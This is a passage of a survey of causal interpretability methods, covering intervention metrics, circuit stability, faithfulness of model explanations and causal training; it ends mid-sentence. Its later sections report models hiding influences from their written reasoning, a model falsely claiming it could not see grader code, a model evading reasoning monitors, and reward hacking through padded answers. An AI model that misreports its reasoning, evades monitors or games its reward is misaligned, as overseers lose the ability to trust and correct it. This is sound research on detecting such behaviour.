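Suppose one direction in a model's activations tracks the gender of a sentence's subject, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. English verbs do not agree with gender, so a competent model does not need to connect the two. We can write each activation as a pair (gender, number), where a negative second coordinate produces a singular verb. "The man next to the counter" might be at (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" at (1, −0.5), so the model continues both with "is".

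We now swap only the component along the diagonal between the two axes. With the man's sentence as base, the source minus the base is (2, 0), whose component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the base gives (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. Both results fit the false hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

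Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the model never connects the two directions. They also prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

Their experiments used rotations followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. This was enough to make gender appear to control verb number in Pythia-1b. An earlier benchmark had proposed that when Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether the ones digits produce a carry. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps appeared to find one.

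Removing the two-dimensional subspace reduced Llama's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model seems to depend on it very little, although other components may have compensated. In both tasks, the direction that separated the prompts was also at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned. Removal gives much stronger evidence for the 28 neurons behind Llama's month arithmetic, since setting them to zero ruined ordinary addition.

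Parasite features also weaken part of the case for a shared router, because restricting the search to linear subspaces does not rule out spurious matches. The case now depends more on the subspace's success in contexts it was not trained on.

### Testing where an explanation holds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their maps on one set of names and tested them on another. Accuracy on the new names was low, as it should be if the maps work like lookup tables. Their maps had passed an easier test, on new sentences built from familiar names. A useful check therefore has to hold out whole categories of input, because a random sample of the same kind of input may not expose the problem.

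An average score can also hide that an explanation holds for some inputs and fails for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate the formula (A and B) or C, where each letter is true half the time. They proposed that one activation stores the final answer. This hypothesis had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78, well above chance but far from perfect.

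To find where the hypothesis held, they linked two inputs if swaps in both directions gave the predicted outputs, then searched for groups in which at least 98% of pairs were linked. The main group was mostly inputs where "A and B" was false. For these inputs the answer is C, so an activation that carries only C appears to carry the answer. Such an activation would score about 0.81 on random pairs, close to what they observed. Adding "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable led them to a near-perfect match elsewhere in the network, and repeating the procedure revealed another variable, A.

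*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a detailed model and a simple one agree exactly under corresponding interventions, this does not show where the detailed model represents each of the simple model's variables. To establish that, a researcher must also assign each variable its own separate block of the network and show that interventions on whole blocks have the predicted effects.

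### Scores on systems with known answers

Researchers rarely know the true explanation of a language model's behaviour, so they can't easily check whether a metric would detect a false one. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics on ten systems whose explanations are known. The systems included a gas, a predator-prey model, a microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a short program. For each system, they paired a valid explanation with deliberately broken ones.

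Metrics based on ordinary outputs, or on what a probe can read, did not reliably separate the two. Causal metrics did best, but one of them, interchange intervention accuracy, detected only two of six specially designed failures. It checks only the output, so it can miss a wrong intermediate step, and it doesn't test whether the parts the explanation leaves out are irrelevant.

The researchers propose an alternative metric, the causal abstraction error. It averages the gap between the explanation's predictions and the system's behavior under random interventions, including some on parts the explanation omits. The metric detected all six failures, although the researchers designed both the metric and the failures. They acknowledge that it does not rule out a map contrived to pass the test, so the non-linear problem remains.

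About 30 interventions were enough to expose a bad explanation in most of the systems tested. If an explanation is wrong on only a fraction p of inputs, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p, whatever the size of the network. For an explanation that fails on 1% of inputs, an evaluator needs about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Circuits that change with the data

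Automatic circuit search methods usually score each connection between components by the average change in the output when the connection's value is patched. A selection rule then decides which connections to keep. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat this process as statistical estimation and measure how much its results vary.

The effects of a model's internal connections vary considerably from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often close to half the mean. Exact measurement takes a lot of computation, so many methods approximate the effects using gradients. With these approximations, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

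The researchers then repeated the whole search on altered data, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts where circuit and full model disagreed |
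|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generating new datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Resampling draws examples with replacement, so a typical resample contains only about 63% of the original examples, some of them repeated, and behaves partly like a smaller dataset. The researchers also didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of their three tasks.

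Changing the search settings had larger effects. In one task, the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt. For the instruction-tuned Llama, one configuration produced a circuit for this task whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on similar shares of prompts, 20% and 19%.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Some of the variation may come from small samples or rough approximations, which better methods could reduce, whereas non-identifiability would persist even with unlimited data. Their index counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core of connections if the others vary between resamples.

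### Different circuits, same mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found such a core. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with D. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. Their searches on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

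The models did not seem to handle rare and common tokens separately, despite differences between the circuits that would normally suggest it. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between frequency bands also worked.

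A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt under one cue and recalling a memorised answer under another. In six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small advantages in the copying task, or specialisation within a single component.

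The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide all this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Their findings suggest that a circuit diagram can change without a change in mechanism. But that does not make all the instability that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard report harmless. Their resampled circuits disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, so many were poor explanations regardless of how much they overlapped with each other.

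If several circuits can implement one algorithm, checking whether two models work the same way may be easier than explaining exactly how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. If two models share an algorithm, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other model as to its own original. They score the comparison from 0 to 1.

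One test of the method used transformers built to detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the six designs sorted the numbers and two counted them. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting designs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On the indirect-object task, the score was 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2 models, compared with 0.73 among Pythia models and 0.92 among GPT-2 models. The method still needs a circuit to decide which components it can safely alter, so an error in that circuit could carry over into the comparison.

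### Confidence intervals that survive repeated looking

Asiaee offers a way to state how precise an interventional score is, called Certified Interventional Fidelity. The evaluator first specifies a distribution of inputs, D, and a distribution of interventions, Π. The quantity to estimate is then

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π

where Y is a score between 0 and 1 for one run. For interchange interventions, Y could record whether the network and the explanation disagree, so that accuracy is 1 − θ. For activation patching, Y is the recovery score, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

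With a number of runs n fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains θ with probability at least 1 − δ. Its half-width is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 2,000 runs and 95% confidence, this is 0.030. But researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when they look good. Every check is another chance to accept a false claim, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, built so that with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains θ. The evaluator can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason. A simple construction replaces δ in the formula above with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), which sums to δ over all possible values of n. This makes the interval wider, with a half-width of 0.070 after 2,000 runs.

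Asiaee gets narrower intervals from a betting argument. To test whether the true mean could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each result:

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) · (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) · … · (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

The gambler chooses each stake λ using only earlier results. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator can therefore reject any m for which the capital reaches 20. Suppose every run scores 0.97 and we test m = 0.90 with the largest stake Asiaee allows, 0.5. Each run multiplies the capital by 1.035, so it passes 20 after 88 runs. This method needs fewer runs when scores are consistent, whereas the width of the Hoeffding interval doesn't depend on how much the scores vary.

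Asiaee applied both methods to circuits of different sizes for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The table shows how many runs the betting method needed to certify, at 95% confidence, that average recovery was above each threshold.

| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Runs to certify 0.90 | Runs to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
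| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

For the 13-head circuit, the Hoeffding method needed 1,875 runs to certify 0.90 and could not certify 0.95 within the budget of 2,000.

Another experiment shows how much the score depends on the chosen interventions. Asiaee used four methods to compress a 512-unit layer to 64, 128 or 256 units in a network that recognises MNIST handwritten digits. The test swapped some of the remaining coordinates between two images and checked whether the original and compressed networks still agreed. When each coordinate had a 50% chance of being swapped, no compressed model reached the 0.90 threshold, and the best scored 0.689. When the chance was 10%, the same model scored 0.990 and passed the threshold after 64 runs. A fidelity score therefore means little without the intervention distribution.

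Asiaee tested the guarantee by repeating an evaluation 500 times in each of several conditions and counting how often the interval contained the true mean. For the betting method, this coverage ranged from 0.930 to 1.000. The lowest figure is for intervals with a nominal level of 90%, so it is above the guaranteed level. It comes from the harshest condition, in which the evaluator looked every 10 runs and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Coverage in that condition was 0.966 at the nominal 95% level and 0.992 at the 99% level.

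The guarantee covers one quantity chosen in advance. A researcher who computes a separate 95% interval for each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small could expect up to about seven intervals to miss the true value, and the interval for the head that looks most important may be one of them. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance by the number of candidates.

Evaluators may also want to focus on interventions that seem likely to fail. The framework allows this by giving less weight to results from interventions sampled more often than under Π, so the estimate still applies to Π. In Asiaee's tests, however, plain random sampling needed the fewest runs at the median, both to expose a poor abstraction and to certify a good one.

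### Why precision does not settle identification

Asiaee states that the framework addresses estimation, not identification. More runs narrow the interval around θ, but the evaluator has already chosen the explanation, the map and the metric. All five circuits in the table passed the 0.95 threshold, including one with only three heads, so the certificate does not single out one of them as the mechanism.

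It would not detect a spurious map either. In the MNIST experiment, an uncompressed copy that always agreed with the original exceeded 0.95 after 125 runs. An untrained Pythia model with a non-linear map that gets every swap right would exceed 0.95 just as quickly, even though the model cannot do the task.

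## Do a model's explanations name the real causes of its answers?

Experiments on activations require access to a model's weights, but most users see only its answer and the reasons it gives. Those reasons are claims about causes, so researchers can test them without the weights. They change one factor in the input, hold the rest fixed, and compare the change in the answer with the importance the explanation gives that factor. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer.

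In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited traits and skills (85%) or age (62%), but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, so gender had affected its choices. Its explanations still never mentioned gender, and one now counted the 54-year-old's age and experience in her favour.

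### Measuring the effect of a concept

A concept here is a readable property of the input, such as an applicant's gender or years of experience. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define its effect both for a single input and on average. If f(x) is the model's output for text x, and concept C changes from c to c′, then

- individual effect = f(x with C = c′) − f(x)
- average effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

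Suppose a model screens 100 women's CVs for interviews and explains each decision. An auditor changes only the gender on each CV and runs the model again. The decision changes for 12 applicants, but none of the explanations mention gender. If nine of the 12 gain an interview as men and three lose one, the average effect on the interview rate is (9 − 3)/100, or six percentage points. This understates how often gender matters, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. The explanations left out a factor that decided the outcome for these 12 applicants, though the omission may have been accurate for the other 88.

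The figure of 12 is also an estimate. For a larger pool of similar CVs, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 20%. If the model samples its output, some decisions would change even between two runs of the same CV, so the auditor needs to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each one leads to an interview.

### Uncertainty about faithfulness itself

Matton and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a score. For each question, a second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the text and writes new versions with one concept altered or removed. The researchers sample 50 answers to each version. They measure a concept's effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

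effect of C = average over c′ of Σ_y P(y | x′) · ln[P(y | x′) / P(y | x)]

Here x′ is the question with C changed to c′, and y runs over the possible answers. In the nursing example, the probabilities for the two applicants go from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%. The effect of gender is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

GPT-4o also judges how often the explanations present each concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between these rates and the concepts' measured effects, across the concepts in a question.

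One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say who is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Mentioned by GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Mentioned by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
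| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 on this question and GPT-4o scores −0.34. Yet GPT-3.5's explanations almost never mention wealth, which had a sizeable effect on its answers, so a model can score well and still leave out the kind of cause an auditor is looking for.

A correlation across three concepts is unreliable, so the researchers estimate it with a Bayesian hierarchical model. The model assumes that concepts of the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, and that faithfulness is similar from question to question. The estimate for each question therefore draws partly on data from the others. For GPT-4o, the plain correlation between the figures in the table is −0.50, while the Bayesian estimate is −0.34, which is closer to the dataset average. The estimate's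 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold, runs from −0.92 to 0.28.

| Model | Faithfulness on social bias questions | Faithfulness on medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

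The least advanced model scored highest on both tasks, but each task had only 30 questions, and the intervals overlap so much that the true order could easily be different.

On the bake-sale question, both GPT models almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity. When Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, both models often picked the man asking for help, though the question was just as ambiguous. The researchers suggest that safety training had made the models cautious about social groups, an influence that the explanations left out. When the researchers instead swapped which man was rich, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now the rich one.

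One medical question was about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. Claude always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

The credible intervals leave out some sources of error. GPT-4o can make mistakes as editor or judge, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. If a CV names a women's college, for example, deleting the applicant's gender may have a measured effect close to zero because the model can still infer it from the college. Explanations that never mention gender would then look faithful.

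### What the changed text should look like

The answer also depends on what else researchers let change along with the concept. For the CEBaB benchmark, Abraham and colleagues asked crowdworkers to edit restaurant reviews, changing one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. This expanded 2,299 original reviews into 15,089 texts. The researchers used the texts to test tools that estimate each concept's effect on a model, not explanations that a model writes itself. Most of the tools did no better than a simple baseline that finds another review with the desired ratings and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews.

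*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactual texts from a structural causal model. In its CV dataset, gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect the applicant's quality. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from these values, using a given persona and template. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers keep the persona, template and noise terms, change the gender, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with deterministic decoding.

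In a pair of LIBERTy statements, changing the applicant's gender may also change their education, so comparing the model's responses gives the total effect of gender, whereas an auditor who edits only the gender measures the direct effect. A model that ignored gender itself could still respond differently to the two statements because the applicant's education differs, and an explanation that cited education would then be accurate.

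Changing the reference can reverse the ranking of explanation methods. An earlier study on CEBaB found that asking a language model to edit a text predicted concept effects better than looking up a similar text. On LIBERTy, the best lookup method put pairs of effects in the right order 74% of the time, while the editing method managed 49%, about the same as guessing. Toker and colleagues argue that language models and crowdworkers edit texts in similar ways, so CEBaB partly rewards methods for imitating human edits. But LIBERTy may favour lookup, because lookup searches among texts generated by the same process as the benchmark's reference texts.

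Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o responds weakly to demographic concepts, probably because of training meant to reduce bias. In CV screening, its response to race and gender was smaller than the effects built into the data. But when it predicted workplace violence against nurses, it responded to race more strongly than the other four models did. We may therefore learn little about a model's behavior on one task by auditing it on another.

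### Edits that change too much

A language model asked to change one thing in a text often changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. They were studying reward models, which score responses and help train other models. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether an opening vowel affected the score, which should have been almost the same without it.

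One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected its typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, because neither has typos. As the researchers added more typos to the dataset, estimates from a single rewrite became less accurate, while those from the double rewrite stayed near zero.

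Rewriting a text twice removes the editor's bias if the editor makes the same kinds of unrequested changes in both directions and those changes affect the score independently of the concept. An editor that made men's CVs more assertive and women's warmer would break the first assumption, and the bias would remain. An auditor can limit this risk for gender by replacing names and pronouns according to fixed rules. Such rules are harder to write for a concept such as leadership experience.

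### Written reasoning as a cause

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, because a model predicts each token from the earlier ones. It can also omit other things that influenced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation omits a cause of its answer by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, they count how often its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The 2026 paper still describes reasoning models as more faithful than models not trained to reason.

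A model's activations can sometimes reveal what its written explanation leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that applied probes to a model's activations before it had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint, and they were as accurate as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate still. The written text was therefore not the best available evidence of whether the model used the hint, though a successful early probe does not show that the model had already decided to use it. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the computation behind each written token into words, layer by layer, and train a classifier on these descriptions to detect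 unfaithful reasoning.

Researchers have to change a model's written reasoning to find out whether it influences the answer. Lanham and colleagues introduced two such tests in 2023, one that cuts the reasoning short and one that removes steps. If the answer stays the same without the last half of the reasoning, that half was unnecessary. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar restriction to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, limiting them to between 10% and 70% of the optimal number of tokens. These tests measure how much a model needs to write, but even a large fall in accuracy would not show that the reasoning mentions everything that affected the answer.

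*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts an error, such as "17 × 6 = 112", into a model's written reasoning and observes what the model writes next. A model that goes on to use 112 is relying on the text, whereas one that uses the correct value, 102, has bypassed it. The paper finds that this bypassing occurs and that the text's causal role depends on the difficulty of the task.

Models can also do several steps of reasoning without writing them down. Redwood Research published a test with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model must answer immediately, so it has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon without writing out either step. Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, got 60% of these two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones. When such a model does write out both steps, the text may describe a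 computation that would have happened without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

### When training changes what the model admits

Training can accidentally make written reasoning less faithful, even without a penalty on the reasoning itself. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalising a property of the final output can also suppress it in the chain of thought. In one experiment, the model often claimed it could not see the code that would check its answer, although it had read that code in the same turn. This did not happen in runs without the penalty. One plausible reason is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so training that changes one can change the other.

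### Can unfaithful reasoning still be informative?

A common reply to these results is that a monitor does not need an account of every influence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* credits Emmons and colleagues, and Sydney Von Arx, with observing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. If a model cannot carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing it down, a monitor can catch the plan even if the text omits many smaller influences. Using a hint takes little reasoning, so the low rates in hint tests may be weak evidence about whether a monitor would catch such plans.

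Evidence from Google's Gemini 4 Argon partly supports this reply. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report found that the model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when motivated, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. The report also describes this monitoring as one of Google's most effective techniques, and the company avoids training directly against its monitors to keep it effective.

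How much a monitor can learn from silence depends on how often the model omits things. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20% of runs and never mentions one it did not take. A mention is then conclusive. If u is the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned, the chance that a run with no mention still involved a shortcut is

P(shortcut | no mention) = 0.2u / (0.2u + 0.8)

| Share of shortcuts unmentioned | Chance of a shortcut when the reasoning mentions none |
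|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 35% | 8.0% |
| 80% (the minimum implied by the hint tests) | 16.7% |

If a model omits a shortcut from its written reasoning 10% of the time, reasoning that mentions no shortcut is strong evidence that the model took none. At the omission rate in the hint tests, the same reasoning is almost no evidence, because it barely lowers the chance of a shortcut from the 20% it was before anyone read the reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting shortcuts than for ruling them out.

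The reply also depends on how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that they can do a considerable amount, though newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 outperformed the later Opus 4.5 on the same test. Omission rates measured in one setting also can't be assumed to hold in another. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) checked models' explanations against their own later behaviour and found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. A developer who wants to infer that an influence was absent because the reasoning doesn't mention it therefore needs to plant known influences in the relevant tasks and count how many the reasoning mentions.

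## Does building in causal structure make models more robust and fair?

The experiments described so far look for causes in existing models. Researchers also try to train or prompt models to rely on the right causes from the start, which should help when conditions change.

### Invariance

Suppose a model predicts which patients will develop a complication. It can use the dose of a drug that causes the complication, or a mark that portable scanners leave on X-rays. At the hospital that supplied the training data, staff use portable scanners for patients they already worry about. Predictions from the mark are right for 90% of patients there and predictions from the dose for 80%, so ordinary training favours the mark. At another hospital, staff use portable scanners mainly for routine cases, and predictions from the mark are right for only 10% of patients. Predictions from the dose are still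 right for 80%, because the drug acts on the body in the same way at both hospitals.

A relation that holds across environments, such as different hospitals, is called invariant. In a structural causal model, moving to another hospital is an intervention that replaces some of the equations. If the equation for the complication stays the same, a predictor that uses only that equation's inputs keeps working.

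With data from several environments, a learner can look for this stability. Suppose the mark is right for 90% of patients at one training hospital and 70% at another. The best estimate of a marked patient's risk then differs between the two, while the best estimate for a high-dose patient is 80% at both. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for features with this second property. It learns a function Φ that extracts features from the input and a classifier β that turns them into a prediction. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e and E for the number of environments, the objective is

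minimise (1/E) Σₑ Rₑ(Φ, β), provided that β is the best classifier for Φ in every environment

This problem is hard to solve exactly, so in practice a penalty replaces the condition:

minimise (1/E) Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ, β) + λ‖∇Rₑ(Φ, β)‖²]

The gradient ∇, taken with respect to β, is zero when no small change to β would reduce the loss in that environment. A large λ therefore pushes the learner towards features for which the same classifier works best in every environment.

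*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that this can fail when there are too few environments. For example, among patients with the complication, two unstable shortcut features might average 3 and 1 at the first hospital and 1 and 3 at the second. The signs are reversed for other patients, and the amount of noise is the same everywhere. The sum of the features averages 4 at both hospitals, so it satisfies the condition. At a new hospital where the features average −3 and −1, the sum would tend to predict the wrong outcome. A third training hospital with averages of 1 and 1 would have exposed the problem, because the sum there averages only 2.

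Their theorem for linear models generalises this example. If the training environments outnumber the shortcut features, the method recovers the best predictor that uses only invariant features. Otherwise, its best solution relies on shortcuts and has a lower training loss than that predictor. A model that reads text or images probably has far more shortcuts available than there are labelled environments.

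Non-linear models can fail even more badly. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data, so its penalty is tiny. But in environments that differ enough from the training environments, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model. If the shortcuts reverse in those environments, the predictor can be wrong on nearly every case. Training on enough environments to cover the range of possible conditions would prevent this, but ordinary training should then do about as well.

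Benchmark results have also been discouraging. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares methods, including invariant risk minimisation, on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, and finds that most perform about as well as ordinary training. The paper's own causally motivated method, however, did better than ordinary training on almost all the datasets.

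### Why trust objectives conflict

Robustness to new environments is only one kind of stability people want from a model. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* that several aims of trustworthy AI each require a model to be stable under a different kind of change.

| Aim | What changes | How the model should respond |
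|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A protected attribute, such as gender | Its behaviour stays the same |
| Privacy | One person's record enters or leaves the training data | Its behaviour stays nearly the same |
| Robustness | The environment, such as the hospital | Its performance stays the same |
| Explainability | Relevant or irrelevant parts of the input | It ignores irrelevant changes and responds predictably to relevant ones |

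A model can improve its accuracy on the original data by using any predictive correlation, including those it should ignore to be robust, fair, or private. These aims can also conflict with one another. For example, adding noise to protect privacy can make a model less fair, because the noise first hides the patterns of small groups, which the data support only weakly.

Binkyte and colleagues accept that a purely statistical method may be enough when developers have one aim and know what kind of change the model will face. With several aims, they argue, developers need to know which dependencies to remove and which to keep. A causal graph separates the routes by which a trait such as gender affects an outcome, so developers can block a route that runs through discrimination and keep one that runs through a real difference in disease risk. The graph does not show which routes are acceptable,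 because a causal effect can be real and still be unfair to use. Binkyte and colleagues present that as a question of values.

### The readmission simulation

To illustrate the argument, Binkyte and colleagues generated 6,000 synthetic patients and trained models to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days. Their structural causal model contains these routes:

- Age group affects laboratory results, which affect readmission. A model may use this route.
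- Age group affects insurance type, which affects readmission, and age also has a small direct effect. The authors treat both routes as unfair.
- The hospital affects readmission through its policies, which is legitimate.
- The hospital also affects an image artefact, which has no effect on readmission.

In the equations, the age group coded 1 has laboratory values 0.8 higher on average, and each unit of laboratory value adds 1.5 to the readmission score. The acceptable route, through laboratory values, therefore adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the score, while the direct route adds 0.2. A method that removes every trace of age would also remove the larger, acceptable effect.

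The researchers compared five logistic models or variants of them. One used age, insurance, laboratory results and the artefact without any correction. Another added noise to all four inputs. A fairness method dropped age and penalised differences between the average predictions for the two age groups. The explicit causal model used the graph to select two inputs, laboratory results and hospital. A partly causal method dropped age and trained on data from six hospitals, four of them simulated additions. It also trained on copies of patients, with insurance types redrawn as if the patients belonged to the other age group.

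The explicit causal model scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The fairness penalty reduced the model's use of insurance, but it also weakened the legitimate route through laboratory results and noticeably lowered accuracy. The partly causal method did best on a hospital held out of training, though this advantage came from training on more hospitals, not from the graph. The graph includes hospital policy as a factor but doesn't specify what an unseen hospital's policy will be.

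A single synthetic model can show that such a case is possible and why one correction helps or harms several aims, but not how often real problems look like this. The researchers gave the causal model the true graph and did not vary the coefficients or test non-linear equations. Some of the causal model's advantages also follow from how the metrics were defined. For example, the researchers measured explainability as the share of variation in predictions due to laboratory results and hospital, so a model with only those inputs automatically scores 100%. They measured both fairness and privacy through insurance type, so dropping that variable improved both.

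Even the accuracy result is hard to interpret, because only the causal model received the hospital as an input, while the others had to infer it from the artefact. Binkyte and colleagues disclose all these limits, and respond to the last by arguing that a developer knows to include the hospital because of the graph. But a developer without a graph might well include it too, and they don't compare the causal model with a non-causal one that receives the hospital as an input.

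### Counterfactual training pairs

Nobody has a causal graph of all the text a language model is trained on, so work on foundation models builds in narrower assumptions. Much of it concerns reward models, which learn to score answers from pairs in which people preferred one answer. If people often preferred longer answers, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a language model trained against it will pad its answers. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the score rises without an improvement in quality.

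In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use counterfactual data augmentation, which adds edited examples to the training data. Their method, Crome, uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. Gemini then rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

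Such edits rarely change only one thing, as the tests on restaurant and film reviews showed. If the worse version is also shorter, the pair could teach the reward model to prefer length. Crome therefore also presents pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. With Δ for the difference between the two scores and σ for the function that turns it into a probability of preference, the loss for a tie is

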